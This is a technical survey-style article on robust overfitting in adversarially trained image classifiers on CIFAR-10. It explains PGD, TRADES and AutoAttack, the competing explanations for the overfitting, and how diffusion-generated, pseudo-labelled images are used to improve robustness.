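# Diffusion-Generated Training Data and Robust Overfitting

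## Robust overfitting and how it is measured

In robust overfitting, an image classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks reaches a point after which further training makes it harder to fool on its training images but easier to fool on new ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that this decline disappears on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, when most of the training images come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into new pictures resembling the originals. Longer training then improves robustness.

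An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. To measure resistance to such changes, researchers first limit their size. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 values. The limit lets an attacker change all of them at once by up to 8 in either direction, about 3 percent of the range. A second common limit, 128/255 in the $\ell_2$ norm, caps the Euclidean length of the whole change (with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1), so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

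CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Most work on generated data uses it to train wide residual networks (WRNs), which are named for their depth and width multiplier. WRN-28-10 has 36 million parameters and WRN-70-16 has 267 million, according to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021). Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a given attack, and robust error is 100 percent minus robust accuracy.

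### Adversarial training and the attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum nested in a minimum. On a finite training set it reads

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

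where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x_i$ an image, $y_i$ its label, $\ell$ the loss (normally cross-entropy), $\delta$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ its limit. The inner maximum is the attack: find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network sees the attacked image in place of the clean one.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from a random $\delta^{(0)}$ within the limit, PGD repeats the update

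$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

For each of the 3,072 values, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. Each value moves a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value that has passed the limit back to it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used ten steps of 2/255, slightly more than enough to move a value from one end of the allowed interval to the other. The single-step version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Ten steps require ten extra passes through the network for each weight update, which is why adversarial training is slow.

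Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the loss values it reached were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any gradient-based attack. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest attacks.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changed the objective. They split robust error into two parts, the images a classifier gets wrong anyway and the images it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that a small push carries them over. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

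$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big\{ \mathcal{L}\big(f(X),Y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean images. The second penalises the network when its prediction changes between an image $X$ and the worst nearby image $X'$. Rebuffi and colleagues, like most later users, measure that change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions. The label $Y$ appears only in the first term, so the second can also be computed on unlabelled images. The weight $1/\lambda$, which later papers write as $\beta$, controls the trade-off between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 5 on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under 20-step PGD rose from 44.68 to 50.64 percent and clean accuracy fell from 87.01 to 81.72 percent. With a weight of 6 and a larger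 network, WRN-34-10, they reached 56.61 percent robust accuracy, compared with 47.04 percent for the model of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack.

PGD is also used to test robustness, where a weak attack can make a fragile classifier look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, identified two causes. The fixed step size works poorly on some networks. Also, when a network is very confident in the right class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to step in. On one CIFAR-10 defence, almost every gradient entry was rounded to zero. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, was enough to make the same attack work.

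Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the output scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients. An image counts as robust if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the published one in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percent.

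Any robust accuracy figure is therefore an upper estimate that depends on the attack, so PGD and AutoAttack figures are not directly comparable. Many papers use both. Rebuffi and colleagues compute their training curves with 40-step PGD (PGD-40), which is fast enough to run throughout training, and use a stronger mixture of attacks that includes AutoAttack's components for the final score.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

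Robust overfitting is the fall of robust accuracy on test images during training while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. To measure it, write $A_{\text{train}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{test}}(t)$ for robust accuracy on training and test images after epoch $t$, let $t^*$ be the epoch at which the test figure peaks, and let $T$ be the last epoch. Three different numbers come out of these curves:

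- best robust accuracy: $A_{\text{test}}(t^*)$
- best-last gap: $A_{\text{test}}(t^*) - A_{\text{test}}(T)$
- robust generalization gap at epoch $t$: $A_{\text{train}}(t) - A_{\text{test}}(t)$

The best-last gap is the measure of robust overfitting. The robust generalization gap compares robust accuracy on training and test images at a single point in training, so it doesn't show whether robust test accuracy has started to fall. *Does Order Matter* (2026) likewise treats robust overfitting and the robust generalization gap as closely related but separate problems. Four invented runs, with robust accuracy in percent, show how much the two gaps can differ.

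| Run | Best test | Last test | Last train | Best-last gap | Robust generalization gap at last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 45 | 85 | 7 | 40 |
| B | 52 | 52 | 62 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 85 | 0 | 25 |
| D | 46 | 46 | 47 | 0 | 1 |

Only run A overfits in the sense defined here, but its best checkpoint is as good a classifier as B's. B and C both have a best-last gap of zero, but C's robust generalization gap is more than twice B's, and C is the better classifier by eight points. Run D has the smallest gaps and is the worst classifier of the four. So a claim that a method eliminates robust overfitting is about the best-last gap, not about how robust the classifier is or how much worse it does on new images than on training images.

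The best-last gap is also biased upward, because the best checkpoint is the peak of a noisy curve. A run whose robust accuracy fluctuates around a constant level will show a positive gap even though accuracy has not declined. Averaging the last few epochs reduces the noise in the final accuracy but does not correct the bias from selecting the best checkpoint.

### Neighbouring failures

Ordinary overfitting concerns clean images, and in modern deep learning it is mild. Networks often fit their training set perfectly while test error holds steady or keeps falling, which is why people train for as long as they can. A gap between training and test accuracy does appear, and in an experiment from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) it reached about 5 percent shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Robust overfitting can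 occur without showing up in clean accuracy. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, robust test error rose by 8.2 points between the best epoch and the end, while clean test error improved slightly, from 13.9 to 13.4 percent. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that test images that were robust at the peak and later lost their robustness tend to remain correctly classified when they are not attacked. On ImageNet, however, Rice and colleagues saw clean error get worse too.

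Catastrophic overfitting occurs in adversarial training with single-step FGSM. The network becomes robust to FGSM but to little else, and a stronger attack fools it even on the training images. Robust overfitting is a loss of test robustness to the same attack used in training, and checking the training images won't reveal it. Rice and colleagues observed both in the same setup. Long training at the previously recommended FGSM step size of 10/255 ended in catastrophic overfitting. Reducing the step size to 7/255 prevented this, but robust test error still rose from a best of 53.7 percent to 59.8 percent by the end of training.

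Robust underfitting means low robust accuracy on both training and test images, as in run D. It usually happens because the network is too small, training is too short, or regularization (anything that limits how closely the network can fit its data) is too strong. Underfitting also brings the best-last gap to zero, so it is easy to mistake for a solution to robust overfitting.

### The experiments of Rice, Wong and Kolter

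Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting and showed how common it is. They used a pre-activation ResNet-18 by default, a WRN-28-10 for the main CIFAR-10 result, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained for 200 epochs with a batch size of 128 and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which they divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They used ten-step PGD attacks for both training and testing. For ImageNet, they continued training publicly released robust models with a five-step or seven-step attack. They recorded the lowest robust test error of any epoch and the average over the last five epochs.

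| Dataset | Limit | Best robust test error (%) | Last robust test error (%) | Best-last gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
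| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows deserve less weight than their size suggests because they are noisy. Rice and colleagues had to smooth the curves over ten epochs for plotting, and the last-epoch figure for $\ell_\infty$ has a standard deviation of almost 9 points. The CIFAR and SVHN rows are much steadier, with deviations of half a point or less. The paper's tables list the ImageNet $\ell_2$ limit as 76/255, but the appendix describes a radius of 3, which is 765/255, so the tables are probably missing a digit. Robust overfitting also depends on the size of the permitted perturbation. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), it is more severe on CIFAR-10 at the larger $\ell_\infty$ limits and fairly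 faint at 2/255.

On CIFAR-10, the best epoch comes right after the first cut in the learning rate. Robust test error drops sharply, then only rises. To test whether the abrupt cut was the cause, Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules: many small cuts over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine-shaped decline, and a cyclic schedule that rises and then falls. All of them still overfitted, and each had a worse best epoch than the abrupt schedule. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 improved the ResNet-18's best robust error slightly, from 46.7 to 46.0 percent, but the error still rose later. On SVHN, where training started from a learning rate of 0.01, overfitting began before any cut.

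Rice and colleagues trained WRN-28 networks of increasing width and found robust overfitting at every width, even though robust error also showed double descent, in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as a network grows. Researchers often cite double descent to explain why huge networks do not overfit. Training for longer also makes a network effectively more complex, so the same reasoning would predict that it helps, but it hurt at every width. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20 lowered the best robust error from 43.2 to 41.8 percent and the final robust error from 51.4 to 48.8 percent, which still left a gap of 7.0 points between best and final.

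Using the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rice and colleagues then tried the standard remedies for overfitting and searched for the best setting of each.

| Remedy | Best robust test error (%) | Last robust test error (%) | Best-last gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 0.2 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 48.6 | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty (weight decay) | 46.4 | 55.2 | 8.8 |
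| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each image) | 46.7 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 46.3 | 49.1 | 2.8 |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2 | 47.1 | 6.9 |

For weight decay, the paper gives the final error as 55.2 percent in one table and 51.4 percent in another, but only 55.2 agrees with the stated gap of 8.8 points. Strong $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties removed the overfitting but caused underfitting, with the training and test curves coinciding at a worse level of robustness. Cutout and mixup reduced the decline, but their best epochs were hardly better than the plain recipe's 46.7 percent error.

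Early stopping worked best among the remedies that need no extra data. In this procedure, some training images (1,000 in this case) are held out, the network is attacked on them after each epoch, and the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy is kept. This checkpoint had 46.9 percent robust error on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set itself, which leaks test information, gave 46.7 percent, so using held-out images raised the error by only 0.2 points. The chosen network was somewhat less accurate on clean images, with 18.2 percent error compared with 15 to 17 percent for networks trained to the end with weight decay or cutout.

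Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on plain PGD training. Their detailed comparison is with TRADES. Zhang and colleagues had cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and, in their released code, stopped one epoch later, just where robust error is lowest. When Rice and colleagues ran the same code to the end, robust error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 percent. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 42.3 percent under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the 43.4 percent that paper had reported. Rice and colleagues say both methods used WRN-28-10, whereas Zhang and colleagues list WRN-34-10. If the networks did differ, TRADES had the larger one, so the conclusion still holds. Both best epochs were chosen on the test set, but the validation experiment suggests that this lowers the reported errors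 very little.

Adding unlabelled photographs, the last remedy in the table, improved the best epoch itself by more than six points, which early stopping could not do. Rice and colleagues took 500,000 of these photographs from a larger collection, labelled them with a standard classifier, and filled half of every batch with them. Most of the 6.9-point gap between the best and last epochs is noise rather than overfitting. Robust test error varied over a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch even after training error had settled, but the smoothed curve was nearly flat. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with the same kind of extra images and found that robust accuracy no longer declined after the learning-rate cut.

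## Explanations of robust overfitting and what they predict for extra data

In experiments by Rice and colleagues, adding half a million photographs to the training set almost eliminated the decline in robust test accuracy late in training. Why the extra images helped depends on what causes the decline. Researchers have proposed several explanations, five of which are supported by a proof or direct experiments. These explanations differ on which training images cause the decline and on whether a larger training set prevents it or only delays it.

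### Too few samples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified the whole training set correctly under attack, but it reached only 47 percent accuracy on attacked test images. They proposed that resisting attacks takes more data than classifying clean images, whatever the training method, and proved this for an artificial problem.

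In their Gaussian model, an example is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A fixed vector $\theta^*$ of length $\sqrt{d}$ marks the centre of the positive class and $-\theta^*$ the centre of the negative class:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

Each number carries a signal of size about 1, buried in noise whose standard deviation $\sigma$ may grow like $d^{1/4}$. The class is hard to predict from one number but nearly certain from thousands of them together. A single labelled example $(x, y)$ is therefore enough to train a classifier that, with high probability, has a clean error of at most 1 percent. This classifier uses $w = yx$ as its weights and predicts the sign of $\langle w, x'\rangle$ for a new input $x'$.

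Robustness within an $\ell_\infty$ limit $\epsilon$ takes more. Averaging $n$ labelled examples, $w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, brings robust error down to 1 percent if

$$n \ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d} \qquad \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \le \epsilon \le \tfrac14$$

and every learning algorithm, however clever, has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1-\frac1d)$, about as bad as guessing, if

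$$n \le c'\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

with $c$ and $c'$ constants and, in the second bound, $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. The second bound holds because $n$ examples give only a blurred estimate of the class centre. If no entry of that estimate exceeds $\epsilon$, an attacker can subtract it from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Nobody who has seen only those $n$ examples can then tell the classes apart.

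A case with $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 6$, $\epsilon = 0.25$ and every entry of $\theta^*$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ shows the mechanism. If the weights are a single labelled example, a new positive example scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so clean error is roughly 0.3 percent. The attacker moves each input coordinate by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of 4.85, so the attack lowers the score by about $0.25 \times 48{,}500 \approx 12{,}100$. This exceeds the average score, and robust error is around 70 percent. Averaging four labelled examples keeps the average score at 10,000 but halves the noise in the weights. The attack then lowers the score by about 6,300, the standard deviation falls to 1,900, and robust error is about 3 percent.

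The proven constants are much looser than this. For $d = 10{,}000$, $\epsilon = 1/4$ and $\sigma$ at most 0.31, the guarantee of Schmidt and colleagues requires $64 \times \frac{1}{16} \times 100 = 400$ examples, while their lower bound is less than one, so only the rate of growth is informative. With sixteen times as many dimensions, the guarantee requires 1,600 examples, while one is still enough for clean accuracy.

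The amount of extra data needed for robustness also depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every number is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Rounding each number back to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. Building such a threshold into a network reduced the data it needed for robustness on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with far less training data than robust accuracy did, which is consistent with the Gaussian model.

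The larger difficulty is that the theorem doesn't involve training time. It limits how robust any classifier trained on $n$ examples can be, which would account for a low peak and a wide robust generalization gap. It doesn't explain why robust accuracy on the same test images peaks and then falls as training continues.

### Memorized one-hot labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that one-hot labels, which assign all the probability to one class, are the wrong targets for some attacked images. Even if an image is correctly labeled, a classifier should be unsure about its attacked version when the image lies near the boundary between two classes. Once the network learns to be fully confident on such attacked images, its robustness on new images falls.

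Dong and colleagues first checked whether networks can memorize to that degree by training a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100 percent training accuracy, even on attacked images. Plain PGD training failed to converge. They attribute this to unstable gradients, because it did converge when they started with the loss on clean images and gradually introduced the attack. A network of this size therefore has the capacity to memorize 50,000 attacked images with random labels.

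Two observations support this explanation. Robust overfitting disappears when the perturbation limit is small, where one-hot labels are more appropriate. Images that are hard for one network also tend to be hard for another. When Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by adversarial loss, the rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means identical order. They then added a temporal ensembling penalty, which keeps the network's prediction for each image close to a running average of its earlier predictions for that image. On a ResNet-18, this cut the best-last gap under AutoAttack from 5.90 to 0.97 points and raised the best robust accuracy from 47.74 to 50.59 percent.

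The remedy supports the claim that hard images cause robust overfitting better than the observations do. Most explanations predict no overfitting at small perturbation limits, and the matching difficulty rankings show that difficulty is a property of the image, but not that hard images cause overfitting. Even the remedy is ambiguous evidence, because the penalty restrains confidence on easy images as well as hard ones.

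### Images that become too easy

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, tested the cause of robust overfitting by removing training images, and they instead attribute it to images with small adversarial loss. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255. At small limits, where robust overfitting didn't occur, most training images had a small adversarial loss. At large limits, the training set was a mixture of images with small and large losses.

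Yu and colleagues then fixed the perturbation limit at 8/255 and ran two ablations. When they dropped large-loss images from epoch 100 onwards, just before overfitting normally starts, the network still overfitted. When they dropped small-loss images from the beginning, the overfitting disappeared. Some small-loss images were easy all along, while others reached a small loss only after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100, and this second group caused most of the overfitting. They interpret this to mean that the network becomes too strong for the attack on these images, and that training on attacks that no longer challenge it makes it less robust.

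Their remedy keeps the small-loss images but stops the network from fitting them further. For CIFAR-10 they set the threshold at a loss of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 22 percent on the correct class, so "small-loss" includes many images the network is unsure about. One version scales the loss of these images up to the threshold. It reduced the ResNet-18's best-last gap under 20-step PGD from 7.86 to 0.03 points, but it also lowered best robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.99 percent with plain training to 28.12 percent. The other version perturbs the network's weights to raise the loss on those images. It reached 50.70 percent under AutoAttack with a gap of 0.38 points.

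The removal experiments do not cleanly isolate the effect of small-loss images. Dropping every image whose loss gets small also prevents the network from fitting its training set closely, and most things that prevent close fitting reduce robust overfitting. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) shows the extent of this fitting in a ResNet-18. Late in plain adversarial training, over 40 percent of training images had a loss below 0.5, compared with 20 percent under the weight-perturbing method of Yu and colleagues.

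The latecomers may also be some of the images that Dong and colleagues call hard, after the network has memorized them. Yu and colleagues reject this explanation because removing large-loss images did not help. But Dong and colleagues had tried a different filter, in which two networks each choose the other's training images and leave out those with suspect labels. It cut the best-last gap under 10-step PGD from 7.72 to 0.75 points, although best robust accuracy fell from 52.64 to 51.27 percent. The two filters differ in design, so neither result refutes the other.

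### Sharp minima in weight space

The adversarial loss of a network can be pictured as a surface over all possible settings of its weights. Where the surface is flat, a small change to the weights barely raises the loss, and where it is sharp the loss climbs steeply. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, connect robust overfitting to sharpness. They moved the weights $w$ a distance $\alpha$ in a random direction $v$, scaled to the size of the weights, and plotted

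$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_{w+\alpha v}(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

computing new attacks at every step. Earlier studies had reused attacks made for the unmoved network, which underestimates the loss, and had not found the expected link.

In a 200-epoch run of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best epoch was the 103rd. The loss surface stayed flat until then and grew sharper as the robust generalization gap widened to 41 points by the end. Early stopping, TRADES and training with extra unlabelled photographs all gave a flatter surface and a smaller gap than plain adversarial training.

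To test whether flatness itself helps, Wu and colleagues attacked the weights as well as the images. Before each update, their method shifts each layer's weights in the direction that raises the loss, by up to a small fixed fraction of their size. It computes the update at the shifted weights and then removes the shift. This adds about 8 percent to the training time. Under 20-step PGD, last-epoch robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.44 to 54.73 percent. The best-last gap fell from 6.40 to 0.43 points on CIFAR-100 and from 8.87 to 3.25 on SVHN.

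Their comparison limits the claim, because the early-stopped network had the flattest surface and the smallest gap but was not the most robust. It had reached only about 60 percent robust accuracy on its training images. Flatness therefore goes with a small difference between training and test robust accuracy, which does not make test accuracy high when training accuracy is low. Dong and colleagues found a similar link when they compared networks trained on true and random labels. Two measures of weight size failed to track the robust generalization gap, as did the curvature of the loss around each image, while flatness in the weights was more reliable.

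Flatness may also be a by-product. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that most methods that reduce robust overfitting end in flatter minima, including its own, which softens the labels. Averaging the weights over the course of training is another such method. Shifting the weights also raises the loss on images the network has already fitted, which is why Yu and colleagues adopted it, so its success supports both explanations.

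Extra data seems to provide some of the same benefit as the weight attack of Wu and colleagues. Training with this attack raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08 to 56.17 percent for a WRN-34-10 trained with TRADES, but only from 59.53 to 60.05 percent for a WRN-28-10 that already had extra unlabelled photographs. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

### Imbalance after the learning rate drops

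*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that the attacker is why adversarial training overfits badly while ordinary training, with the same networks and similar recipes, hardly does. This is a different team from the Wang, Pang and colleagues who trained on diffusion images. The paper treats adversarial training as a game in which the attacker adds patterns typical of another class and the network tries to classify the image correctly. At a constant learning rate, the two reach a balance and robust accuracy levels off. Lowering the rate lets the network fit finer detail, which tips the balance against the attacker.

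One explanation attributes robust overfitting to what the network learns after the learning-rate cut. Suppose an attack adds a faint dog-like texture to a training photograph of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the cut, the network memorizes the correct label for this photograph and so learns to associate the dog-like texture with "cat". At test time, an attacker can strengthen the texture already present in a photograph of a dog and make the network classify it as a cat.

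Several experiments fit this account. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no robust overfitting when they never cut the learning rate, but it followed immediately when they did, whichever epoch they chose. They also collected attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and retested it on them from epoch 150. It classified fewer than 25 percent correctly without a cut and most of them correctly with one. The dog-and-cat example also implies that if training images of class A were often mistaken for B before the cut, test images of B should be mistaken for A after it. The correlation between these two kinds of error rose steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.

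They also varied the attack's perturbation limit from 0 to 20/255. Robust overfitting grew worse up to a limit of about 10/255 and then eased. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on one-hot labels, because those labels should become less suitable as the limit grows. Possibly, at very large limits, the network can no longer fit its training images and so memorizes little.

The SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues are the main counterexample, because they overfitted before any learning-rate cut. But they started at the rate that the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first cut, so the low rate may matter more than the drop. Avoiding the cut doesn't solve the problem, because the best epoch depends on it. Wang, Li and colleagues keep a cut but make it smaller, restrain the network or strengthen the attack afterwards, and they report little or no robust overfitting even after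 500 epochs.

### Cure or delay

All five explanations predict that extra images help, but whether the benefit lasts depends on how often the network sees each image. In the CIFAR-10 work on generated data, an epoch means 50,000 images processed, whatever the size of the training set, so 200 epochs amount to 10 million images. That is 200 passes per image for the original training set and 10 for a fixed pool of one million images. Few of these experiments used extra data, so most of the predictions below are inferred from the proposed mechanisms.

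| Explanation | Why extra images help | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Each new image improves the estimate of what the classes look like | Cure, given enough new images, though the theorem concerns the robust generalization gap and not the decline |
| Memorized one-hot labels | The network sees each hard image fewer times | Delay, because new hard images have equally unsuitable labels |
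| Images that become too easy | Images take longer to reach a small loss | Delay, until the network has fitted the pool |
| Sharp minima | Training with extra photographs leads to a flatter surface | Cure, for as long as the surface stays flat |
| Imbalance after the cut | A false pattern has to hold up on more images before the network learns it | Delay for a fixed pool, and a cure only as the pool grows without limit |

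Extra data can delay robust overfitting for longer than anyone trains. If the network is too small to fit the whole training pool, robust test accuracy never starts to decline. The memorization experiment of Dong and colleagues used only 50,000 images, so it doesn't show whether a network can fit a larger pool.

Generated images raise a problem for the sample-size explanation that real photographs don't. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every procedure that turns $n$ examples into a classifier, including training a diffusion model on those examples and then training the classifier on its output. A diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 images therefore cannot overcome such a limit. If its images improve robustness, ordinary adversarial training must have left some of the information in the 50,000 images unused. Schmidt and colleagues allow for this, because their bound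 applies to methods that must work for nearly any class centre, and an algorithm with built-in knowledge suited to real images could need fewer examples.

Wang, Pang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the cause of robust overfitting was still debated, and it still is. Dong's and Yu's teams drew opposite conclusions from removing training images, and at least two explanations can account for why attacking the weights helps. The label, small-loss and imbalance explanations agree more on timing: in all three, the damage happens when the network starts to fit attacked images it used to get wrong. Enlarging the training set in a run of fixed length both adds new images and reduces the number of passes over each image. An experiment has to vary these two separately to show whether extra data prevents robust overfitting or only delays it.

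## How generated images are used in training

Researchers choose how many generated images a classifier receives and how many times it trains on each one. Their procedure has changed little since 2021. They train a diffusion model on the original training images, sample a large pool of new images from it and label each one. Often they keep only the images whose labels look most reliable. They then adversarially train the classifier on batches that mix original and generated images.

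Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) described this procedure for CIFAR-10 in the preprint *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, which they later split into two papers. The half on generated images became *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), and the other half became *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept almost the same training setup but took their images from a newer diffusion model. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still treat that version as the state of the art and reuse its released pools of 1, 20 and 50 million images.

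### The diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, its developers add random noise to real images and train a network $D$ to recover the originals, in one common form by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma,\varepsilon}\,\big\| D(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\ \sigma) - x\big\|^2$$

where $x$ is a real image, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, which varies from example to example. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and apply the network repeatedly, lowering the noise level each time, until a clean picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture. The 2021 papers used the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM). Wang and colleagues used the elucidating diffusion model (EDM) of 2022, which needs only about 20 sampling steps and produces images statistically closer to the real ones.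 An unconditional model draws from all classes at once. A class-conditional model takes the class as an extra input, so its user can request a cat.

For CIFAR-10, all three teams used diffusion models trained only on the 50,000 training images. Rebuffi and colleagues used a publicly released DDPM and confirmed with its developers that they had used no other data. This restriction allows a fair comparison with classifiers trained without outside data.

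Researchers have applied the rule less strictly to TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 training images. Gowal and colleagues generated images for it with a DDPM trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues compared an EDM model trained on TinyImageNet alone with one trained on ImageNet. Their WRN-28-10 reached 23.40 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack with images from the first and 31.30 percent with images from the second. The two runs also used different ratios of original to generated images, but the extra ImageNet photographs probably account for most of the difference.

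### Labelling the pool

Adversarial training needs a label for every image, but an unconditional diffusion model doesn't provide labels. Rebuffi and Gowal's teams therefore trained a separate WRN-28-10 classifier on the original images with ordinary, non-adversarial training. They labelled each generated image with the classifier's most probable class, called a pseudo-label. The classifier was 95.68 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 test images. It isn't particularly resistant to attacks, but it only has to label unattacked images, and ordinary training gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training.

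A non-robust labeller could still harm training if a generated image happened to be adversarial to it. The image would then lie within the perturbation limit of a realistic image but carry a different label, so training would push the robust network toward conflicting predictions in the same small region. Gowal and colleagues consider this unlikely because even strong gradient-free attacks need thousands of queries to find an adversarial image, so random sampling should rarely produce one.

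Generated images can help even when their labels aren't very accurate. When Gowal and colleagues labelled the images with a classifier that was 74.47 percent accurate, their WRN-28-10 reached 58.15 percent robust accuracy under a mixture of AutoAttack and another targeted attack. It reached 60.73 percent with more accurate labels and 54.44 percent with no generated images. The TRADES loss may explain some of this tolerance, because it trains the network to keep its prediction stable under attack even when an image is mislabelled.

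Wang and colleagues avoided pseudo-labels by using a class-conditional EDM. They generated 500,000 images of each class and used the requested class as the label, which is wrong only if the model generates something else. With a pool of one million images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack using the class-conditional images, compared with 62.45 percent using pseudo-labeled images from an unconditional EDM. The class-conditional images were also slightly closer to real ones, so better labels may account for only part of the gain.

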